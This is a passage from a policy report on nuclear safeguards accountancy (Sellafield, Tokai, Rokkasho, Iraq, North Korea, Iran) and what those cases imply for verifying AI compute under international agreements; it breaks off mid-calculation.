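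After the leak, Thorp's operator, BNFL, said that its accounting system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time. The 2001 claim that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at Thorp was, according to Lyman, a bluff. One partial defence is that the pipe broke just before the measuring tank, so an account that started from the tank's measurements would have missed the leaked solution. That does not explain why Euratom's inspectors, who had access to process data and ran their own statistical tests, apparently noticed nothing either.

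A court fined the operator £500,000 plus costs, and The Independent's *Nuclear firms fined £4m for safety lapses that led to radioactive leaks* reported a further £2 million penalty from the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owned the site. The shutdown reportedly cost £1 million a day in lost revenue, and regulators did not consent to a restart until January 2007. The US Department of Energy's safety bulletin *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) put the expected clean-up cost at more than $500 million. A brief inspection of the cell floor in August 2004 would have avoided most of these costs.

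In February 2006 the European Commission, which enforces Euratom's rules, formally warned the operator that Sellafield's accounting and reporting fell short. The Commission said in its *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006) that it had not found any actual loss or diversion. The operator challenged the warning in court, which suspended its legal effect. The two sides then agreed on a programme of improvements, and the Commission withdrew the warning in August 2009, according to its *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), the Polish text of the decision's summary.

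### What an unexplained gap means

A few months before the discovery at Thorp, an annual audit listed 29.6 kg of plutonium at Sellafield as unaccounted for. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said the amount was within international standards and that there was no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. Kuperman and colleagues place the gap at the site's mixed oxide fuel plant, while Lyman's earlier paper says only that it was at Sellafield. Neither gives a cause. The gap did not directly prompt the 2006 warning, according to edie, an environmental news site.

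Operators and inspectorates regard such figures as a normal result of measuring large quantities of material. If error is the cause, the differences should fall on both sides of zero, and in Britain they do. These are some of the figures for one year from Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2019/20*, where a minus sign means an apparent loss:

| Site | Plutonium (kg) | Uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium (kg) | Low-enriched uranium (tonnes) |
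|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sellafield | −2.058 | −0.018 | +2.116 |
| Dounreay | +0.008 | +0.942 | under 0.001 lost |
| Harwell | +0.032 | nil | nil |
| Springfields | nil | nil | −1.652 |

A pattern like this makes a large, steady loss at every site unlikely, but is much weaker evidence about any single figure. Sellafield's apparent loss of 2.058 kg of plutonium would be a normal measurement error for a site that size, but the account would look the same if someone had taken 2 kg.

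The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25* shows an apparent loss of 5.6 tonnes of uranium across Urenco's operations at Capenhurst, where the company enriches uranium. The regulator says that an investigation of the apparent loss at ChemPlants, one of the Urenco companies there, accounted for all the material. The regulator's *Sellafield inspection ID 53948* (2026) reports that a September 2025 inspection gave Sellafield's material balance and accounting records a green rating.

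The operators' other argument is that nobody relies on the balance alone. Japan's science ministry cited seals, cameras, inspections and checks of the plant's design when it ruled out diversion at Tokai. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted material there. This argument is strong in several of the cases, because the missing plutonium was in sealed gloveboxes, waste tanks or a heavily shielded cell and would have been hard to steal. But Kuperman and colleagues note that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant, given all its pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. Accountancy is also weakest in those parts.

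Lyman sees the same history as a series of failures. Large discrepancies went unresolved for years or decades, and he argues that the IAEA was reluctant to treat them as possible violations of safeguards agreements. His argument is the stronger one on whether accountancy met the agency's own goals, because a system that needs two years and $100 million to establish whether 69 kg of plutonium is still in the building cannot give timely warning that 8 kg is missing. He does not say that anyone took material, and his evidence does not contradict the operators on that question.

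None of these investigations uncovered a diversion. That is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot prove that there was none, because a careful diverter who stayed within the measurement error would have left much the same record as a plant where nothing was diverted. The cases also don't give a failure rate, since critics collected them because they were bad, and nobody has compared them with all the balances that closed without trouble.

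The plants were also in countries with little reason to cheat. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, and Japan generally cooperated with inspectors. The plants' records are good evidence of how badly bulk plants can measure plutonium, but they provide little evidence of what happens when a government falsifies its accounts, as some did elsewhere.

### Rokkasho, still unfinished

Japan's science ministry promised in 2003 to apply the lessons of Tokai to the much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Specialists from several countries had been working on Rokkasho's safeguards since the 1990s, and Lyman regarded the result as the state of the art, but he objected to some of the cost-saving measures. For example, the IAEA has to share a laboratory with the operator, which gives the operator a chance to tamper with samples.

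Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant, acknowledged in 2006 that even an overall measurement error of 0.7% to 0.8% would leave the system far from able to detect the loss of one significant quantity. She later recommended extra measures, including random inspections at short notice. Kuperman and colleagues report that these were still not in place in 2014. They also cite a total uncertainty of 6% for a system that measures relatively pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium inside the plant. An error that large would badly limit what frequent balances could detect. The earlier example of a plant with 200 kg in its tanks and pipes assumed an error of 2%. At 6%, the errors in the opening and closing inventories alone would raise the detectable loss from about 19 kg to 56 kg.

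None of this has been tested in a full year of commercial operation. Construction of the Rokkasho plant began in 1993, and the operator has postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). Much of the latest delay comes from the safety review, including a long study of how the ground would behave in an earthquake, according to International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The official deadline is the end of March 2027. In May 2026 the governor of Aomori, the plant's home prefecture, said that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government said that the date had not changed. The operator finished presenting its case to the safety review in June, according to Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). By mid-September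 the plant was still incomplete, nuclear-news reported.

*New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that the operator plans to separate 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028. The operator expects the annual amount to reach 3.2 tonnes in the financial year that begins in April 2030, which is less than half the throughput Miller assumed. At that rate, with Miller's 1% error and one balance a year, the detectable loss would be about 105 kg, or 13 significant quantities. With Johnson's 0.7% error, it would be about 74 kg, or nine significant quantities.

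## What happened in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the IAEA found that each had left nuclear material or activities out of its declarations. Unlike the British and Japanese examples, these cases test how well accountancy works when a government hides nuclear material or activities.

### Iraq's undeclared uranium

Iraq's safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Most of its declared material was at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. The most sensitive part was high-enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors. Inspectors came about twice a year, checked the fuel and correctly found that none was missing.

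During the 1980s Iraq also built a weapons programme that used uranium it had never declared. It extracted much of this uranium from phosphate ore and purified it at a secret plant in the north. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, it enriched uranium in calutrons, machines that send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve than the uranium-238 atoms, so the two collect in different places. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then switched to cheaper methods. Iraq also worked on gas centrifuges and on the design of a weapon.

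None of this uranium could appear as material unaccounted for, because Iraq had never entered it in its accounts. A count of chips in declared data centres would likewise miss chips hidden elsewhere.

Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter on routine inspections because their access was limited to agreed strategic points. Iraqi scientists also irradiated undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium from it.

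### The plan to seize the reactor fuel

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and its leaders decided they needed a bomb quickly. They planned to take the safeguarded fuel, dissolve it, recover the uranium and enrich part of it further in a small set of centrifuges. The fuel held roughly enough uranium-235 for one weapon, which they wanted by about April 1991.

Inspectors visited in November 1990, while Iraqi engineers were preparing the equipment, and correctly reported that all the fuel was there. American-led air raids stopped the work in January 1991, before Iraq had processed any of the fuel. After the war inspectors accounted for the fuel, and the last of it left the country in 1994. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and Iraq released more of its records.

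An inspection would have exposed the seizure, because a missing fuel assembly is easy to notice. But inspectors visited only about every six months, so Iraq could have started just after they left in November and worked until spring before anyone counted the fuel again. That was about as long as its schedule required. It could also have turned the inspectors away when they returned. Monthly visits would have shortened the time between counts, but they would not have revealed the plan, because inspectors would have found nothing missing until Iraq moved the fuel.

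Iraq left the fuel alone until it was facing a war. Throughout the 1980s it took the slower and more expensive route of enriching undeclared uranium. It may have done so because it thought inspectors would notice missing fuel. But the fuel was enough for only about one weapon, so a government that wanted a steady supply of bombs would have needed its own enrichment plant anyway.

Routine safeguards did not find Iraq's secret programme. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector's information and American satellite images helped them find the calutrons, which Iraqi soldiers were moving around on trucks. Dust samples also contained uranium that Iraq had enriched without declaring it.

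### How isotopes contradicted North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its first report, it declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, or about 1% of a significant quantity. It said operators had separated this in a single campaign in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The plutonium was where North Korea said it was, so an inspection that checked only the declared material could have ended without finding a problem.

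The inspectors also sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from reprocessing, and wiped surfaces inside the plant to collect dust. Laboratories then used the isotopes in these samples to check North Korea's account in two ways.

The first check gave dates from the decay of plutonium-241, whose half-life is about 14.3 years, into americium-241. Reprocessing removes americium along with other impurities, so newly separated plutonium contains almost none, and the americium then builds up at a known rate. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately:

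e^(0.0485t) − 1

This gives 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Samples of plutonium separated in a single campaign should all give the same age, but the samples from North Korea pointed to at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Poor separation could leave some americium behind, but that would only make the plutonium look older than it is. The 1991 date therefore meant that someone had separated or purified plutonium again after the only campaign North Korea had declared.

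The second check compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 captures a neutron and becomes plutonium-240. When a plant reprocesses a batch of fuel, the plutonium it recovers and the traces it leaves in the waste should have the same mix of isotopes. At Yongbyon they did not match, which meant that some of the waste had come from different fuel. North Korea must therefore have separated plutonium that it had not shown the inspectors.

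Inspectors could not tell from either check how much plutonium there was, because a gram and a kilogram leave dust with the same isotope ratios. To estimate the amount, they needed to measure the rest of the waste or reconstruct the reactor's history.

Satellite images showed two undeclared sites near the plant that looked like waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to both under a special inspection, which can go beyond the strategic points covered by routine inspections. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported North Korea to the Security Council in April.

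Inspectors also looked for evidence in the reactor's core, which held about 8,000 fuel rods. They wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions and measure their radioactivity. This would have shown how long the rods had been in the reactor, and so whether North Korea had already replaced an earlier load of fuel and taken its plutonium. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the core quickly and mixed up the rods, which destroyed most of that evidence. Outside estimates of the hidden plutonium ranged from grams to more than a significant quantity.

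North Korea froze its plutonium programme later that year under a deal with the United States. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Laboratory work had quickly exposed North Korea's declaration as false, but once the country refused access, the IAEA could not establish how much plutonium the declaration had left out.

### Correct and complete

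A declaration is correct if the material in it matches what the state has, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Iraq's declaration of its reactor fuel was correct, but its declaration as a whole was badly incomplete. The model agreement had always covered undeclared material too, but the IAEA acknowledged in a 2002 booklet that in practice the system had focused mainly on what states declared. The cases of Iraq and North Korea showed that this was not enough.

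The agency had a chance to check completeness in South Africa, which wanted to help. The country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty in July 1991. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to report on whether South Africa's first declaration was correct and complete. Inspectors checked whether the uranium produced matched the uranium declared by working through years of operating records from the country's enrichment plant, the kind of records North Korea would not have handed over.

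One change the IAEA could make under existing agreements was to ask for the designs of new plants much earlier. Code 3.1 originally required design information only 180 days before a new plant was due to receive nuclear material. A modified version requires it as soon as a state decides to build, so an unreported construction site is a violation even if no uranium has arrived.

### Environmental sampling

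The agency also began routine environmental sampling in the mid-1990s. Inspectors wipe equipment, walls and floors with cotton cloths and send the cloths to specialist laboratories. Work with nuclear material nearly always releases some dust, and cleaning rarely removes all of it. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs a few trillionths of a gram, but a mass spectrometer can measure its isotopes.

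Laboratories examine particles one at a time because each keeps the enrichment of the material it came from. If a laboratory dissolved the whole cloth and measured the average, a few high-enriched particles would be undetectable among thousands of natural ones. Analysed separately, a single particle can contradict a declaration that a plant never enriched uranium beyond 5%.

Environmental sampling finds evidence that accountancy would miss, since dust can remain long after nuclear material is removed, even if the material was never entered in the books. But inspectors cannot tell from a particle how much material was present, and they may not be able to tell where it came from. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which Iran attributed to second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Comparisons with parts from Pakistan largely supported that explanation. Inspectors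 also need to know which building to sample and be able to get inside it.

### The additional protocol

Wider access needed new legal authority. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the model additional protocol, which a state signs in addition to its safeguards agreement. It requires the state to declare a much wider range of nuclear activities, including uranium mining, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Much of this involves no material that would appear in the accounts.

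The protocol also extends access from the strategic points to any place on a nuclear site, and to other locations where nuclear material may be present. These visits are called complementary access. Inspectors normally give a day's notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. If a state cannot provide access to certain other locations, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's questions by other means. The same IAEA booklet says that complementary access should not be mechanistic or systematic. Inspectors use it to follow up questions and cannot search a country building by building.

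States do not have to sign an additional protocol. By September 2002, five years after the IAEA approved the model protocol, 64 states had signed one, but only 27 were applying one. A state can also stop applying its protocol. Iran applied its protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021.

### Uranium at undeclared places in Iran

During that second period, inspectors used complementary access under the protocol at three undeclared locations in Iran (Turquzabad in 2019, and Varamin and Marivan in 2020) and found particles of processed uranium at all three, according to the IAEA (2024). A material balance could not have revealed this uranium, because none of the three locations was in the accounts.

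The agency concluded that at a fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had drilled flakes from a disc of natural uranium metal and processed them chemically at least twice. Iran had declared neither the work nor the metal (IAEA, 2024).

The evidence of what had happened at each site was weaker. The agency thought Iran had carried out explosive experiments at Marivan to prepare for using neutron detectors. Iran said another country had operated a mine and laboratory there and left the uranium behind. The agency called this explanation "possible" and had no further questions about the site by May 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. In reply to a later agency assessment, Iran said its security authorities had found signs that sabotage had contaminated the locations.

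That assessment, which the agency sent to governments in May 2025, was less tentative. It described the sites as part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran had run until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The agency reached its main conclusion more than 20 years after the work had ended, and it still did not know where the material was.

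### A discrepancy that moved to another account

Accountancy exposed a related problem at two declared sites in Iran. Scientists at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran had once made uranium metal from natural uranium. Iran later sent solid waste from the laboratories to its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, where staff dissolved it. The uranium in the waste could then be measured properly, and the result did not match what Iran had declared.

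Iran submitted corrected accounts for the conversion plant. In March 2024 IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Board that the agency considered the discrepancy there "to have been rectified" (IAEA, 2024). He added that the waste must have contained less uranium than Iran had declared about 20 years earlier.

That correction created a gap in the laboratory's account. Suppose a laboratory has 100 kg of uranium and records that 60 kg is in its store and 40 kg went to another plant as waste. The plant dissolves the waste and finds only 25 kg, so its account is 15 kg short. If the state changes the recorded shipment to 25 kg, the plant's account balances. But the laboratory can then account for only 85 kg, and has to explain what happened to the other 15 kg.

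This happened in Iran, though with different quantities. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024) reports that the agency found uranium unaccounted for at the Tehran laboratory, and that measurement error could not explain it. The institute is a Washington research group that has long been critical of Iran's programme. In August 2024 the agency gave Iran the final results of its evaluation. The institute's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that in the May 2025 assessment, the agency linked the missing uranium to the undeclared sites.

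Iran settled the discrepancy at Isfahan on paper, but nobody has established where the laboratory's uranium went. The uranium mattered more as evidence than as bomb material, since a significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, far more than a laboratory's waste would contain. Iran's declarations contradicted one another, and because the agency kept every account for decades, a measurement at one site could expose an old misstatement at another.

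### From a verified stock to an unknown one

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over the undeclared sites. It also found that the agency was not able to verify that there had been no diversion, the wording in paragraph 19 of the model agreement. On the same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors.

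The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives its last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, for 13 June 2025. These are the amounts in the form of uranium hexafluoride, with the significant quantities calculated from the highest enrichment in each group:

| Enrichment, up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
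| 60% | 440.9 | 264.5 | 10.6 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 36.8 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 301.2 | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 47.8 | 0.6 |

The second row treats all of that uranium as high-enriched.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and the agency estimated the rest from plant records. The unverified 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. Iran had argued that the treaty does not prohibit enrichment to 60% and that the agency fully monitored its stock. The figures largely support the second claim for this declared stock up to 13 June. The agency noted that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty had made uranium enriched to this level.

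After the strikes, the agency had no new measurements. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2025) records that the agency told Iran on 30 July 2025 that verification was overdue, because its goal was to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of high-enriched uranium within a month. The report also states that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the nuclear material at the bombed sites.

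Continuity is hard to restore because inspectors can no longer rely on their old measurements. If they return, they will have to find and measure the material again. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, and some may have leaked from damaged containers. A shortfall might then be impossible to explain, since destroyed uranium and diverted uranium would both be missing from the inventory.

The agency had already lost track of how many centrifuges Iran has, because it has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble them. This is a problem for any future account of the uranium, since a hidden plant could use undeclared centrifuges to enrich material further.

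### Seventeen months without inspection

Iran still let inspectors into some sites. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and that autumn inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station and four undamaged facilities in Tehran. On 20 November the Board demanded more information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

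By early February 2026 the agency had noticed regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to check the inventory, and Iran refused. The uranium enriched to 60% would weigh about 650 kg as uranium hexafluoride. A single lorry could carry that much, and satellite images would not show what was inside.

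The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In June, after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, the IAEA's chief expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, citing its failure to cooperate over the uranium traces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, and that sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

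When the agency sent governments its next report, on 13 November 2026, 17 months had passed since the strikes began, compared with the goal of one month. After the bombing, Iran may lack the plants to make weapon components as quickly as the agency's conversion times assume, but 17 months is still far too long for accountancy to give a timely warning.

Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors have never seen it. The agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex. Iran stopped applying the modified Code 3.1 in 2021. The rule would have required Iran to report the plant when it decided to build it, and inspectors might have checked the design long before the war.

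Iran says it is refusing inspectors because it remains under threat. It cited the American president's public threats to attack its nuclear facilities again, and worried that information given to the agency could leak, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran said it would resume full safeguards when conditions allowed. Its fear of another attack is credible, since the two countries have already bombed its facilities in two campaigns. But the safeguards agreement has no provision for suspending inspections, and Iran's reason for withholding access doesn't make the material any easier to verify.

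The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) also reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. This power station runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, so it is among the least worrying sites in Iran's programme. Iran's nuclear chief rejected the inspection demands again at the end of November, according to ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

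The agency has said that it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of the uranium, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It has not said that Iran diverted the material. Grossi said in March that the agency believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was still in the Isfahan tunnels. That may be correct, but a judgement about where the material probably is cannot replace an inventory.

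### How much three cases can prove

The three cases support the claim that accountancy can expose contradictions between a state's declarations and the material inspectors can measure, sometimes many years later. It cannot find uranium that was never in the accounts, and it stops producing new evidence when inspectors lose access. The first limit follows from how a material balance works, and Iraq illustrates it. Three countries are too few to show how often governments will exploit either limit.

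Iraq, North Korea and Iran are also an unrepresentative sample, since people study them because investigators found something there. The sample leaves out any government that hid its programme successfully, and any that considered cheating but decided against it because inspectors would probably notice. The IAEA had reported only six states for non-compliance by 2022, which could mean that safeguards deter cheating, that few governments want nuclear weapons, or that some violations remain hidden.

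War also affected two of the three cases. Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's programme because Iraq lost a war and had to let them in. In Iran, military attacks interrupted inspections that had been keeping good track of the declared uranium. Neither outcome is strong evidence of what would happen in a peacetime dispute.

The additional protocol has been tested even less. Iraq and North Korea hid their work before it existed, and Iran never brought its protocol formally into force. South Korea is a more encouraging example. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, it disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. But South Korea was willing to admit the work and let inspectors investigate. No known case shows whether the protocol would uncover a large weapons programme in a state that had it fully in force and was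 determined to deceive inspectors.

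## Which properties of nuclear material AI compute shares

Inspectors can account for sealed cans of plutonium almost perfectly, but at a large reprocessing plant, under the same treaty, they would probably miss the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. Comparing where accountancy worked with where it failed helps to show which properties of nuclear material made it possible, and AI compute has only some of those properties.

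### What made nuclear material accountable

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material. Iraq hid its programme from inspectors for years but still had to extract and enrich uranium, and North Korea had to separate plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes getting weapon-usable material as the hardest step, and designing and assembling a bomb as relatively simple. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on a few materials and pay much less attention to physicists, computers and conventional explosives.

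Uranium and plutonium also don't vanish when someone moves them. If a state takes 8 kg from a store, the store holds 8 kg less, and to hide the removal the state has to falsify an entry or replace the missing material with something else. When Iran corrected the account of its conversion plant at Isfahan, a gap appeared in the account of a laboratory in Tehran. At Thorp, plutonium on the floor of a sealed cell produced a 3% discrepancy, which the staff took for a paperwork error. Some material changes in reactors or decays in storage, but physicists can calculate how much.

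For accountancy to work, inspectors must also be able to measure the material themselves instead of taking a government's word for the quantities. No government can change the rate at which plutonium-241 decays into americium, which is how laboratories contradicted North Korea's declaration using samples of dust and waste. The contrast between item and bulk facilities is the best evidence that measurement matters separately from the material's other properties. The plutonium dust at Tokai was just as necessary for a bomb as plutonium in a can, and it was still in the gloveboxes, but the operator needed more than two years and $100 million to establish how much was there.

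Production in a small number of plants helped inspectors less. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are the main places where a state could get material ready for a weapon, so inspectors know which declared sites to watch most closely. But Iraq built its own enrichment equipment from a design the United States used in the 1940s, and routine inspections did not find it.

Finally, physics keeps the amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon within a fairly narrow range. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium is partly a political choice, and critics have proposed figures as low as 1 kg. The disagreement is serious, but after nearly half a century the figures differ by at most a factor of eight, and no known weapon design needs only a few grams.

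### Was it because fuel gets used up?

A popular explanation for the success of nuclear controls is that nuclear fuel gets used up. A power station has to keep buying more, so its suppliers retain some influence and every delivery creates a record. On this view, chips are poorly suited to this kind of accounting, because a company buys a chip once and can use it for years.

Reactors use up only a small part of their fuel. In typical spent fuel from a power reactor, about 95% of the original uranium is still uranium, and about 1% has become plutonium, the material that inspectors worry about most. The rest has split, and the operator records it as a nuclear loss.

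Using nuclear material also makes its accounts less reliable, because some amounts have to be calculated rather than weighed. At Tokai, 29 kg of the 206 kg gap in the accounts was radioactive decay that nobody had subtracted. Accounts are most reliable for material that is not in use. In June 2025, inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which was stored in containers.

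The need for fresh fuel gives suppliers influence over governments, since they can stop deliveries to a country that misbehaves. But this influence doesn't help anyone detect a loss, and it didn't extend to Iraq's secret programme, which got much of its uranium from domestic phosphate ore.

Computation is a much purer case of something that gets used up, because it is gone as soon as a chip has performed it. Yet it is harder to track than plutonium, so being consumable does not make something easy to account for.

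### The chip and the computation

People use "compute" for both the chips and the work the chips do, and the two would need different accounts.

An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. It is a solid object that lasts for years and can carry a serial number. An inspector can take the number of chips previously recorded at a site, add deliveries, subtract removals and compare the result with the number of chips in the racks. The difference should be zero, as in a store of spent fuel. The sampling formula for cans of plutonium also works unchanged for chips. Chips are easier to account for in this way than most of the material in a bulk plant, where some of it collects as dust in the ventilation ducts.

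Chips are harder to find than nuclear material once they have left the accounts. They give off no characteristic radiation, and moving a crate of them leaves no particles for inspectors to collect. Heavy electricity use and heat can help reveal a large data centre, but chips stored in a warehouse use no electricity and give off no heat.

Computation exists only while a chip is running. An inspector who examines a chip in March cannot tell from the hardware whether it was training a model or idle in February, unless a device recorded its activity at the time. The finished model may still exist, but its owner can encrypt or delete the file. The inspector also cannot infer from the model's size how much computation was used to train it, because a developer can train a small model for a long time.

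There is a partial substitute for the conservation of mass, which is that a chip has only 24 hours in a day. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and an inspector looks at a period of 90 days. The chips can supply:

10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours

If the company declares workloads that took 18 million chip-hours, it has to explain the other 3.6 million. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies keep a database of all the compute they use. The company may say that the chips were idle or broken during the undeclared hours. An inspector can't check this by weighing what remains, as they could with nuclear material, because an unused chip-hour disappears just as completely as a used one.

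The company could also divert a few per cent of every chip's time, much as a state can divert plutonium by taking 40 g from every can. It could make the hours balance by exaggerating how long its declared work needed, and the count of chips would still be correct because none would be missing. Detecting the diversion would require independent evidence of what the chips were doing, such as meter readings or repeated calculations.

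Lost evidence about compute is also harder to replace. Inspectors who miss a month at a plutonium store can come back and measure the plutonium, but they cannot check a missed month of computation afterwards unless a trustworthy record of it exists.

### Why count compute and not something else?

Developing AI also takes data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and sometimes water. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper whose lead author also wrote the 2023 study, compare these as things that governments could account for. They ask how specialised each one is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up:

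| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Specialisation matters because inspectors of a specialised resource can ignore most other activities. An account of all electricity would have to cover homes and steelworks. Large AI data centres often have their own substations, which makes them easier to find, but a developer could make its demand less conspicuous by spreading its chips over many sites. Water use is an even less useful indicator, since some data centres replace evaporative cooling with chillers that need no water.

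Something with a large physical footprint is harder to hide. Algorithms are fairly specialised, but they fit on a small storage device and anyone who has them can copy them. People are harder to copy, but counting engineers reveals little about what they are working on.

These ratings are Baker and colleagues' judgements and have no numbers attached, but the ranking is convincing because only chips do fairly well in both columns. It establishes only that compute is the easiest of the six to account for, which does not mean it is easy. Plutonium would do well in both columns compared with the other things a bomb-maker needs, and it also has a fixed mass and emits radiation.

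Compute's supply chain may make it easier to account for than nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips, while each of the dual-use goods on the international list of controlled nuclear exports has between six and 59 manufacturers. A government that wanted to count every advanced chip could start at a handful of factories, whereas uranium ore exists in many countries. Iraq built calutrons in secret, but it would be very hard today for a country to secretly build a competitive chip factory.

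That advantage may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period of concentrated manufacturing is ending, and that the most important verification hardware may take about as long to develop as that period has left. Concentrated manufacturing also does not prevent chips from being smuggled after they leave the factory.

Plutonium below a critical mass produces no chain reaction, but AI chips have no comparable threshold. A slightly smaller group of chips can usually do the same work in slightly more time, and slightly less computation tends to produce a slightly weaker model. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" loosely, as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, because no specific quantity is known to be especially significant.

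Governments have had to choose a number anyway, usually in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP has also been influential. Belfield explains that regulators use these thresholds as proxies for a model's capabilities because people often discover those only after training.

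### The case against the analogy

Critics have a strong argument that these proxies go out of date. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published set of training methods and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations, pairing methods from one year with data from another, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is:

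12.0 × 3.7 = 44

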